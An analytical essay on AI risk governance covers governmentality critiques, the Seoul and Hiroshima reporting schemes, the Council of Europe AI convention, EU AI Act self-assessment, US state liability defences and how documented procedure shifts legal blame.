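A scholar of governmentality can interpret almost any policy as confirming the theory. If the EU adds rules for AI companies, the scholar can say that it is governing them by classifying them. If it removes rules, as the Commission proposed in 2025, the scholar can say that it is leaving companies to manage the risk themselves, which is responsibilization. If it consults the public, it can be said to be recruiting citizens to govern each other. Hasib and Eko's categories have a similar problem. They note that transparency and accountability are central to Kantian ethics and equally important to techno-governmentality, so the same sentence can count as evidence of respect for people or of control over them.

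The usual reply is that governmentality is a set of questions, not meant to predict anything. This is fair, but then saying that a policy "is" governmentality is not a finding. Narrower claims can be tested. Paul's claim would be hard to defend if the interviews and documents showed that officials had chosen the risk categories from evidence of harm and had hardly discussed competition. To test the claim that registers shape decisions, a researcher could give the same test results to 40 hospital teams, half with a form that has a field for one overall miss rate and half with a form that has fields for rates by age. If both groups chose the same remedies, the form would matter much less than scholars in this tradition suppose.

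The approach also offers no standard for judging which policy is better. Dean describes its task as investigating how people calculate risks and what they use the calculations for. A medical director deciding whether to tolerate 20 missed patients will not find an answer there. Writers who make recommendations take their standards from elsewhere. Kaminski values compensation for the injured, and Hasib and Eko turn to Kant and to democratic theory. Orwat and colleagues call for democratically legitimate choices about acceptable risk and further political debate about them.

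Defenders can answer that a critique is useful even if it offers no remedy. Older patients who learn that the 8 percent limit was a choice can challenge it. That is a benefit, but the claim that the hospital ought to listen to them also requires a theory of fairness or democracy.

Finally, much of the work on AI relies on texts. Galan and Schmidt studied a proposal, and Hasib and Eko studied two documents. Paul's interviews go partly beyond texts, but she spoke to people close to policymaking rather than those who have to apply the rules. None of these researchers observed a company or hospital using a risk register. The food inspection research comes closer to practice, and it supports the tradition's main claim, since the same rules led to different risks depending on who applied them.

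### The case for more calculation

Martin Ebers, a law professor, defends risk-based regulation as the right approach in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but argues that important parts of the AI Act do not follow it. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, publicized the study, which suits its members' interest in lighter rules. Ebers presents the paper as independent academic research, and its arguments should be answered regardless of who promotes them.

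Ebers accepts much of what the critics say about the facts. Citing Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, he argues that lawmakers used little evidence when they chose the risk categories and that the result is a largely arbitrary political compromise. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall within a high-risk area of the Act just because of where people use it, and its provider then has to show that it deserves an exemption. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. According to Ebers, France and Germany lobbied to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below that line. That lobbying is what one would expect from Paul's account of market-making.

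Ebers draws the opposite conclusion to many Foucauldians. If the categories are political, he wants better evidence, case-by-case assessment and obligations proportionate to the danger. He thinks the Commission can do much of this through guidelines and by amending the list of high-risk uses. He also wants regulators to weigh a system's benefits separately against its risks, as European law on medical devices already allows.

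The first row of this table shows a new assumption, that nurses at the hospital worked without the model, and the second shows the model as it was at sign-off.

| Sepsis cases missed | Under 75 (800 patients) | 75 and over (200 patients) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| With the model | 40 | 20 | 60 |

A regulator who looks only at the model's 60 missed cases might ban it, which would leave 30 more cases a year undetected. Ebers is right that this comparison matters, and a critic who distrusts calculation in general would miss it. But the model also misses five more older patients than the nurses did, and the calculation cannot determine whether 35 fewer missed cases among younger patients justify five more among older ones. Ebers acknowledges that risk analysis tends to add up harms across society and can dismiss even a severe harm to an individual, so it fits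 poorly with fundamental rights. With better data, the hospital could estimate these numbers more precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether the benefit to younger patients justifies the harm to older ones.

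## Riskification and reporting in international AI agreements

The hospital's medical director can make that decision, but nobody has the authority to make it for rival governments and the AI companies based in their countries. In international agreements on AI, participants therefore mostly agree to assess their own risks and report what they have done. A theory from international relations suggests that this results partly from describing AI as a risk rather than a threat.

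### Threats to defeat and risks to manage

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. The concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars who study international security. They argue that an issue becomes a security problem when leaders successfully describe it as one, which lets them do things the public would not normally accept, such as restricting people's rights.

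After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many scholars treated the politics of risk as a broader and more permanent form of securitization. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that it was something different. Riskification means presenting an issue as a condition that makes harm possible and calls for lasting precaution. An army about to blow up a dam would directly cause a flood, and people can try to stop it. Houses on a flood plain do not cause floods, but they make a disaster possible. The town has no enemy to defeat, so it has to keep managing the danger, for instance by restricting where people build.

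Corry wrote about climate change and thought each approach had advantages and dangers. One apparent advantage of riskification is that rivals can discuss a shared condition without calling each other enemies. A danger is that the measures have no natural end, because a risk such as flooding is never finally defeated. Describing something as a risk also does not rule out a military response. Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, cites research on armed forces that treated climate change as a risk and used this to justify military measures against its effects.

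### Two official sentences

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in May 2024, contain a clear example of riskification. Companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The promise concerns what a model makes possible, which companies are expected to keep measuring and managing, rather than a particular attacker or emergency.

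The other sentence comes from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the Assembly said in October 2026 that AI offered significant opportunities while "also posing major threats". Although the Assembly used the vocabulary of securitization, it did not securitize AI, because it neither claimed that AI endangered anyone's survival nor asked for emergency powers. It was worried about jobs, education and public services, and it wanted a transition to AI that protects workers.

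The Seoul text comes closer to securitization in its strictest clause, where companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Giving up a product is an exceptional measure for a company, but the clause still follows the reasoning of risk management, because the company would impose the measure on itself after a routine assessment. Full securitization would look more like a president announcing that a hostile state's AI will soon disable the country's defenses and that the army must take over the data centers immediately.

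Corry's concept fits AI less well in another respect. In his model, policy sets out to change the thing that is in danger, like the town on the flood plain. Under the Seoul commitments, the public is in danger but the companies are supposed to change. Lingevičius, who applied the model to the EU's AI policy, found that the EU wants to protect fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety, none of which can manage itself. People who face a risk that others manage need some way to find out how well it is being managed, and international agreements rely on reports for this.

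### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies initially made the Seoul commitments, and four more had joined by February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. The main document each company promised to publish was a safety framework, due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each company writes its own framework for the public. It may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but it should share these with trusted parties such as its home government. The text appoints nobody to check the frameworks, and companies only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their risks. The text sets no penalty for a poor or missing framework, and companies may change their approach if they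 give their reasons publicly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, the list showed that 12 of the 20 companies had published one, although xAI's was still a draft. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts these two as failures, for a total of eight.

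Publishing a framework fulfilled only part of the commitment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies on every part of it. None received higher than a B- and six received an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The deadline still seems to have had an effect. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that more than half had announced theirs that year. If these are the companies on METR's list, at least seven of them announced their frameworks in the first three months of 2025. Some might have done so anyway, but such a cluster around the deadline would be a surprising coincidence. Progress stopped after the deadline, and in December 2025 METR listed the same 12 companies with frameworks and the same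 six with none.

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shared thresholds would have let outsiders hold every company to the same limits. A year after Paris, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks typically had no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

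### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether companies follow the code. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose, with 39 questions on subjects such as testing, security and labels for AI-generated content.

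Organizations write their own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full. Its staff check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* state that staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD lists participants under a Hiroshima brand and displays their logos, but says that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

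The only penalty is that the OECD may remove an organization that reports too rarely, gives false information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. This makes a report slightly more than promotional material, since an outsider who discovers a contradiction can take it to the OECD. But the OECD does not look for contradictions itself, and they are hard to establish when a report is vague.

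The best evidence on the reports comes from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It covers the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States, and a survey of 110 people in the field. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and most organizations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The organizations described their safety tests but seldom gave results such as error rates.

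The questions were partly at fault, because many asked whether an organization did something but not how. The vendor of the hospital's triage model could truthfully answer that it tests every update before release, including the one that made the model worse for older patients. OECD staff would have no reason to object, since the answer would be complete.

Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers of the most capable models gave less specific information than they could have, even though they face intense public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail. These developers relied on documents they had already published, or linked to them instead of answering. This may be efficient, but linked pages can change, so later readers may be unable to tell what a company originally reported.

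The study also found that some organizations benefited from using the questionnaire to clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. These benefits do not depend on anyone outside the organization reading the report. However, the evidence for them comes from what participants told the researchers, and nobody has measured whether the organizations' systems became safer.

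The first round eventually produced 25 reports. In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler second version with separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or use AI. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Mistral AI also pledged to take part, although when METR checked in December 2025, the company had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Such a framework sets limits on a company's own products, which is harder than describing its practices in a report.

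### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires states to ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed repeatedly and that the results lead to preventive measures. States must also be able to ban certain uses of AI.

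Unlike the other two schemes, the treaty treats the people affected by an AI system as readers of its documentation. According to the Council of Europe, they must receive enough information to challenge the system's use or a decision made with it, and must be able to complain to an authority. At the invented hospital, the family of the 81-year-old woman with sepsis could use such a right to ask how the tool had ranked her. They would have a personal reason to look for mistakes and an authority to report them to, which a reader of a Hiroshima report would not.

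These duties have large gaps. The treaty does not cover national defense, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a state can apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option, Ukraine chose the second, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

States report to a Conference of the Parties, where representatives of the member states examine how far each state has carried out the treaty. The Conference can publish findings and recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone. Governments that expect to be examined themselves may also hesitate to criticize each other.

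The Council of Europe has written a method for the assessments, HUDERIA, and has added practical materials for using it. Assessors consider how serious a harm to human rights would be, how many people it would affect and how likely it is, then write a plan to reduce the risk. eucrim's *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments* describes the approach as "socio-technical", meaning it covers people's choices and social conditions as well as the software. For the triage model, this would include whether nurses mute the alerts.

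The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* describes the method as guidance that states may adopt, adapt or ignore. According to the method's text, it is also not meant to help interpret the treaty. A state that assesses risks much less thoroughly than the method recommends would therefore not break the treaty merely by departing from HUDERIA.

According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It still needs at least four more, so no state has to submit a report yet.

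| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima framework | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | The company | The company or other organization | The state |
| Who reads it | The public, with more detail for governments | The public | Other member states; people affected by a system get separate information about it |
| Who verifies it | Nobody appointed | OECD staff, for completeness only | The Conference of the Parties |
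| What follows from a bad report | No penalty | Possible removal from the list | Findings and recommendations |
| Status | 12 of 20 companies had a framework in December 2025 | 25 first-round reports, more than 50 pledges for the second version | Not in force |

### When the report is what the agreement produces

Critics of such schemes worry that reporting becomes the agreement's main product. Governments want to leave a summit with a result, and when they cannot agree on how much risk an AI system should be allowed to pose, they can still agree to ask for reports, because reporting doesn't commit them to a particular level of safety. Officials then count participants, since reductions in risk are much harder to count. To attract more participants, they keep the questions easy and avoid ranking the answers. The number of reports grows without anyone having to make a system safer. This argument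 extends Power's from organizations to agreements between states, which he did not write about.

Some of the evidence fits these critiques. The OECD called the publication of the first 19 reports a "milestone" before anyone had established whether they were accurate or useful. Bogen and colleagues cite interviews in which participating organizations objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports, and think companies may resist making the reports easier to compare if that would expose their weaknesses. At the launch of the second version, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices "will contribute to the adoption of AI". This resembles Paul's argument that EU officials use risk regulation partly to build a market.

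The more demanding schemes also have less participation or compliance, as the critics would predict. The Hiroshima questionnaire is the least demanding and is gaining participants. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to set limits, and eight of the 20 did not fully do so. The treaty would create legal duties, and only one signatory has ratified it. But ratifying a treaty usually takes years, and the schemes have different kinds of participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

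The weakest part of the worry is the assumption that easy questions will stay easy. The OECD's second version has separate questions for model developers and users of AI, which should make reports from similar organizations easier to compare. If the scheme had started with difficult questions, too few organizations might have taken part for it to be worth improving.

### What shared language makes possible

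Defenders of these agreements can reply that a common language of risk lets rivals cooperate. Two states that call each other's AI a threat have a reason to hide what they know and build faster. If both instead describe the loss of control over AI as a risk, they can exchange methods for measuring it without first settling their other disputes. Inspectors can also later check the promises that companies and governments have written down in similar terms.

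China is the most important case for the first part of this reply, because companies there and in rival countries described the problem in much the same way without a treaty. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, made the Seoul commitments at the summit. But when Chinese companies later made their own safety commitments at home, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strikingly similar to the Seoul ones. In both sets, companies promised to search models for severe dangers by attacking them, to be open about what models can and cannot do, and to build organizations that keep the models secure.

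Agreement on wording had not yet led to the same actions. By late 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments had published a framework, although five companies from elsewhere had not fully done so either. Similar wording may also have been easy to agree on because the promises were voluntary and general. A Chinese and an American laboratory running the same test and exchanging the results would be better evidence of cooperation.

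*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that G42, like Anthropic, has promised to commission outside reviews of whether it follows its framework. As with California's fines, the way to check a voluntary document came after the document itself.

Reviewers can check whether a company has kept a commitment only if the commitment is specific enough. The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in company frameworks so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there are no standardized external audits of the frameworks.

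Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises is mixed as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' files from theft. This may be because anyone can look for a watermark, but outsiders cannot see most of a company's security. If so, inspection is most needed for promises whose results the public cannot observe, and public reports help least with those.

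The two positions lead to different predictions. If reporting is a first step, organizations' second and third reports should contain more test results, and the OECD or someone else should begin to check some of them. If reporting is the end product, participation will grow while the answers remain as general as they were in 2025. Bogen and colleagues have suggested that each report state which parts an independent auditor has checked and what the auditor found, a modest change that would help show which position is right.

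### A score for 21 governance instruments

An online analysis from April 2026 scored 21 existing laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and declarations on how well they cover 29 types of AI risk. An instrument received 0 if it did not mention a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained specific provisions and 3 if it also had a means of enforcing them. The average score was 0.64. No voluntary framework received a 3 for any risk, which is consistent with the Seoul and Hiroshima texts.

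The average is easy to misread because it falls when instruments specialize. Suppose that each of the 29 risks had one strong, enforceable instrument scoring 3, and that the other 20 instruments did not mention that risk. Every risk would be fully covered, but the average would be only 3/21, or about 0.14. A low average therefore does not show that most risks lack rules. The author's finding that 11 types of risk received almost no coverage from any instrument is more informative.

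The scores also reflect one person's reading of the texts and don't measure what the texts achieve. For example, New York City's law on hiring algorithms would probably get a 3 for discrimination in hiring, although few of the employers students checked had published an audit.

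## How documented procedure shifts legal responsibility

A company that files a poor report under an international AI agreement usually faces no legal consequences. Documents matter more under national and EU law, because they can determine who has to prove what and sometimes who pays.

"Responsibility" can mean having caused a harm, having had the duty to prevent it, or having to pay for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these and other senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the story of a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. At the invented hospital, each of the three senses could apply to a different party. The vendor's update may have caused the death of the 81-year-old woman with sepsis, the hospital may have had the duty to test the update, and an insurer may have to pay her family.

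A record can make the cause of her death easier or harder to prove, but it cannot change the cause. Contracts, instructions for use and risk registers can shift duties by assigning tasks to someone. Whether they can also shift the cost depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so proof of a careful procedure may be enough to win. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was, so the same proof helps it much less.

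### The provider as its own judge

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system, here the triage vendor, most of the work of showing that the system is acceptable. *Article 9*, which covers risk management, requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it probably excludes a shortage of nurses to answer the alerts.

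The risk that remains must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges. In practice the vendor does, because it runs the risk management system and usually needs nobody else's approval for the result.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires a written quality management system that covers design, testing, data and incident reporting, and sets out what managers and staff are accountable for. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission asked for a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001, which sounds similar, has goals and definitions that do not match the Act's.

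The vendor then has to show that it meets these requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including hiring and emergency triage, follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider checks its own quality system, technical documentation, development process and plans for monitoring the system after sale. On that list, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the rules for their sector, so a triage tool that also counts as a medical device may well need an outside assessor.

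By signing a declaration of conformity, the vendor assumes responsibility for compliance and cannot later claim that the duty belonged to someone else. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the vendor is the first to decide whether an update is substantial.

Critics object that the Act leaves its hardest question, which risks are acceptable, to providers, who have the most to gain from a lenient answer. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original approach to acceptability was unworkable. It recommended that providers weigh costs and benefits, that stakeholders be more involved, and that regulators give guidance. The final Article 9 calls for "an appropriate balance" in the choice of measures but does not require providers to consult anyone affected.

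Another proposal, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, is to read "acceptable" in light of the established safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the vendor's tool already meets the vendor's own limit, but €50,000 of extra work would prevent ten missed sepsis cases a year. The vendor could stop there if the limit alone defined what is acceptable, but under the British principle it would almost certainly have to do the work.

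Defenders of the Act reply that self-assessment is only the first step. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, examine the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to more systems, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

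This is a good reply if authorities use their powers. New York's hiring law also had fines, but the city agency waited for complaints and received two. The Act's authorities were also set up late, which the EU gave as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even strict enforcement would not compensate the woman's family, because fines go to the state.

### Late standards and new dates

Providers can strengthen their position by following harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* sets out. According to the Commission's FAQ, this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity".

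How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. If it set a maximum difference in miss rates between age groups, a vendor that met it would have given evidence of how its system performs on patients. If it only required vendors to choose a limit and record their reasons, authorities would have to presume conformity based on evidence about the vendor's process. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so it does not decide a family's claim for damages.

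The standards for the AI Act are late. A draft standard for quality management went out for public comment on October 30, 2025, according to *Standardisation of the AI Act*, the Longterm Wiki's copy of a Commission page. The Commission said in its FAQ that it expected the first standards to be finished in 2026, and that it would then review them before any could create a presumption of conformity.

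In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A vendor that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling that type without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, including some that would make the system safer.

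Under the same regulation, the Commission can no longer impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans and is to publish a voluntary one instead. A plan tailored to a company may suit its product better, but authorities will find it harder to compare monitoring across providers.

The regulation also states that codes such as the Code of Practice for general-purpose models "do not grant a presumption of conformity", whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* described the Code's signatories as presumed to conform to the Act. Developers can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance.

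### American credit for following a framework

US states have experimented with giving firms legal credit for risk management. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In a case brought by the attorney general, the court would have presumed reasonable care if an employer had carried out the law's specific duties. These included a risk management program, an impact assessment and a yearly review of the system for discrimination. The law measured the program against NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

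The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a second protection, a defense for firms that complied with a recognized framework and took specified measures to discover and correct violations. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that a firm had to prove it met these conditions, and that the law did not affect people's other claims and remedies. The law therefore gave firms limited protection, and because of the yearly review, a firm could not earn the presumption with policies alone.

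None of this ever applied, because the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports. The new law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

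The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains neither the presumption nor the framework defense. Under the bill, compliance "is not a defense to and does not otherwise excuse noncompliance" with any other law. The bill also drops the old duty of reasonable care, so firms no longer need a defense to it. They must inform people, keep records and offer human review, and existing discrimination law still applies.

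The new law limits how far a contract can shift the cost of discrimination. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the software developer 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. The developer owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. A contract clause requiring the employer to reimburse the developer for the developer's own part in the discrimination would be void. But a developer is not liable for uses it did not intend, document or market, so it has a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. An employer that reads the description carelessly could have to pay the full $100,000.

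Texas has kept a framework defense in its *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026 and bans several intentional misuses of AI, including deliberate unlawful discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce the act in court, and the accused firm first has 60 days to correct a violation. A court must presume that the firm took reasonable care, whether or not it followed any framework. It is unclear what this presumption adds, because the main prohibitions concern intent.

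Under a separate defense, a firm escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Discovering it through outside feedback or adversarial testing can also provide a defense. Suppose a company that sells tenant-screening software learns from an internal review that an employee set the tool to reject applicants of one religion. The company would have a defense even though the discrimination was deliberate. Rewarding discovery makes sense because firms would otherwise have a reason not to look for violations. The clause does not require the company to have fixed the tool, though a court might read that condition into it.

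| Law | What the firm shows | What it gains | What it still faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | It followed a listed harmonized standard | Authorities must disprove conformity | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and claims for damages |
| Colorado 2024, never applied | It carried out the required program, assessment and reviews | A presumption of reasonable care | Evidence against the presumption, and claims under other laws |
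| Colorado 2026, from January 2027 | It gave the notices and kept the records | No defense under other laws | Discrimination claims, with fault divided |
| Texas, in force | It found the violation itself while following a framework | No liability under the act | Claims under other laws |

### From company procedure to legal standard

Similar protections can also arise without lawmakers enacting them. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this process and called it legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it regulates. Her book *Working Law* (2016) traces it through US employment discrimination law.

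The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it precisely or specify how employers could show they had complied. Personnel managers and lawyers responded by creating written policies, training and complaint procedures, which spread because they looked fair and seemed likely to protect employers in court. Managers often handled complaints of discrimination as personality clashes or poor management. When employees sued, employers' lawyers pointed to the procedures. Over time, judges began to treat having such procedures as a sign that the employer had not discriminated.

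In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave complaint procedures a formal role in some harassment cases. If a supervisor's harassment did not lead to something like dismissal or demotion, the employer could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it offered. A woman who stayed silent because she feared retaliation could lose on the second point.

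Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished judges who only mentioned a company's procedures from those who treated them as relevant and those who deferred to them, inferring compliance without examining whether the procedures worked. Deference grew over the period and was more likely when employees had little power or when the judge had to rule on something hard to observe.

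This is better evidence than Power offered for the audit society, because the researchers drew a random sample and defined in advance what they would count. But court opinions show how judges reasoned, and a judge who inferred too much from a complaint procedure may still have reached the right result. To show that deference denied people justice, researchers would also need to know how often those employers had discriminated.

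The legal scholar Ari Waldman extended the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws use vague terms such as "reasonable" security, which compliance staff and software vendors define in practice through assessments, policies and training records. Drawing partly on interviews with people who do this work, Waldman argued that these measures had begun to substitute for actual privacy. His evidence is stronger on what happens inside companies than on how judges decide cases.

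The early steps are already visible in AI. "Acceptable" risk is as vague as anything in privacy law, and certifiers and consultants already sell ways to demonstrate it. There seems to be no comparable study of whether judges defer to AI frameworks, and few AI cases have reached a judgment that could show it. The finding about hard-to-observe matters gives some reason to expect deference, since a judge can read a risk register far more easily than she can evaluate a model.

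The Texas law and the first Colorado law also differ from Edelman's account, because legislators chose to reward compliance structures before courts had considered them. An explicit legislative choice is easier to reverse than a habit of reasoning spread over a thousand judicial opinions, and Colorado reversed its choice within two years. Researchers could check whether judges are forming that habit anyway by applying Edelman's categories to AI rulings as they appear, looking for judges who accept a certificate or framework as proof of care without asking what it did for the people affected.

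### The human who absorbs the blame

Procedure can also move responsibility onto an individual. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

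One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made mistakes that stalled the plane. But years of automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and the cockpit gave them confusing signals. Accounts that stop at pilot error leave out the people who designed how work was divided between the pilots and the automation.

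In a later case, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that she had been looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers, who tend to stop paying attention when automation works well.

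Vasquez had a clear duty and the power to brake, so she bore some responsibility. Her case still fits Elish's concept because the company had helped create the conditions for her failure, and only she was prosecuted. The concept would excuse too much if it covered every machine operator. It applies best when someone has a duty on paper but lacks the time, information or authority to carry it out.

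The clinician at the hypothetical hospital is closer to that case than Vasquez was, because she has to use her own judgment without knowing that the tool has become worse for older patients. If the patient's family sues, the triage protocol will show that a human made the final decision.

Laws have started to define what an overseer needs. The AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Colorado's more detailed new law, "meaningful human review" requires a reviewer who is trained for the task, has authority to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and does not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output.

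These definitions make it harder to treat human review as a formality, but Colorado's does not mention time. A reviewer who has to reconsider 200 rejected job applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she upholds 198 of them, nobody can tell from her signatures whether she agreed with the software or deferred to it. An employer could find out by adding 20 files with planted errors and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the employer needs to change her working conditions before it relies on her review. Colorado also requires review only after an adverse decision, if the affected person asks for it, and only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

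### Records as evidence of fault

The best reply to the claim that documentation lets companies escape responsibility is that without records, an injured person may be unable to prove anything. A verdict against Tesla in August 2025 supports this reply. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, who had been standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone, so he could easily have taken all the blame.

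A federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Data the car recorded around the time of the crash was important evidence. Tesla had said it could not find this data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it.

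The record in this case was an automatic log, which nobody had written to make the company look careful. A risk register can also help a plaintiff, for instance if it shows that managers knew of a danger and accepted it. But a company controls the wording of a register much more than the contents of a log. Either record helps only plaintiffs who can obtain it, and most cannot count on an expert to recover what a company has failed to produce.

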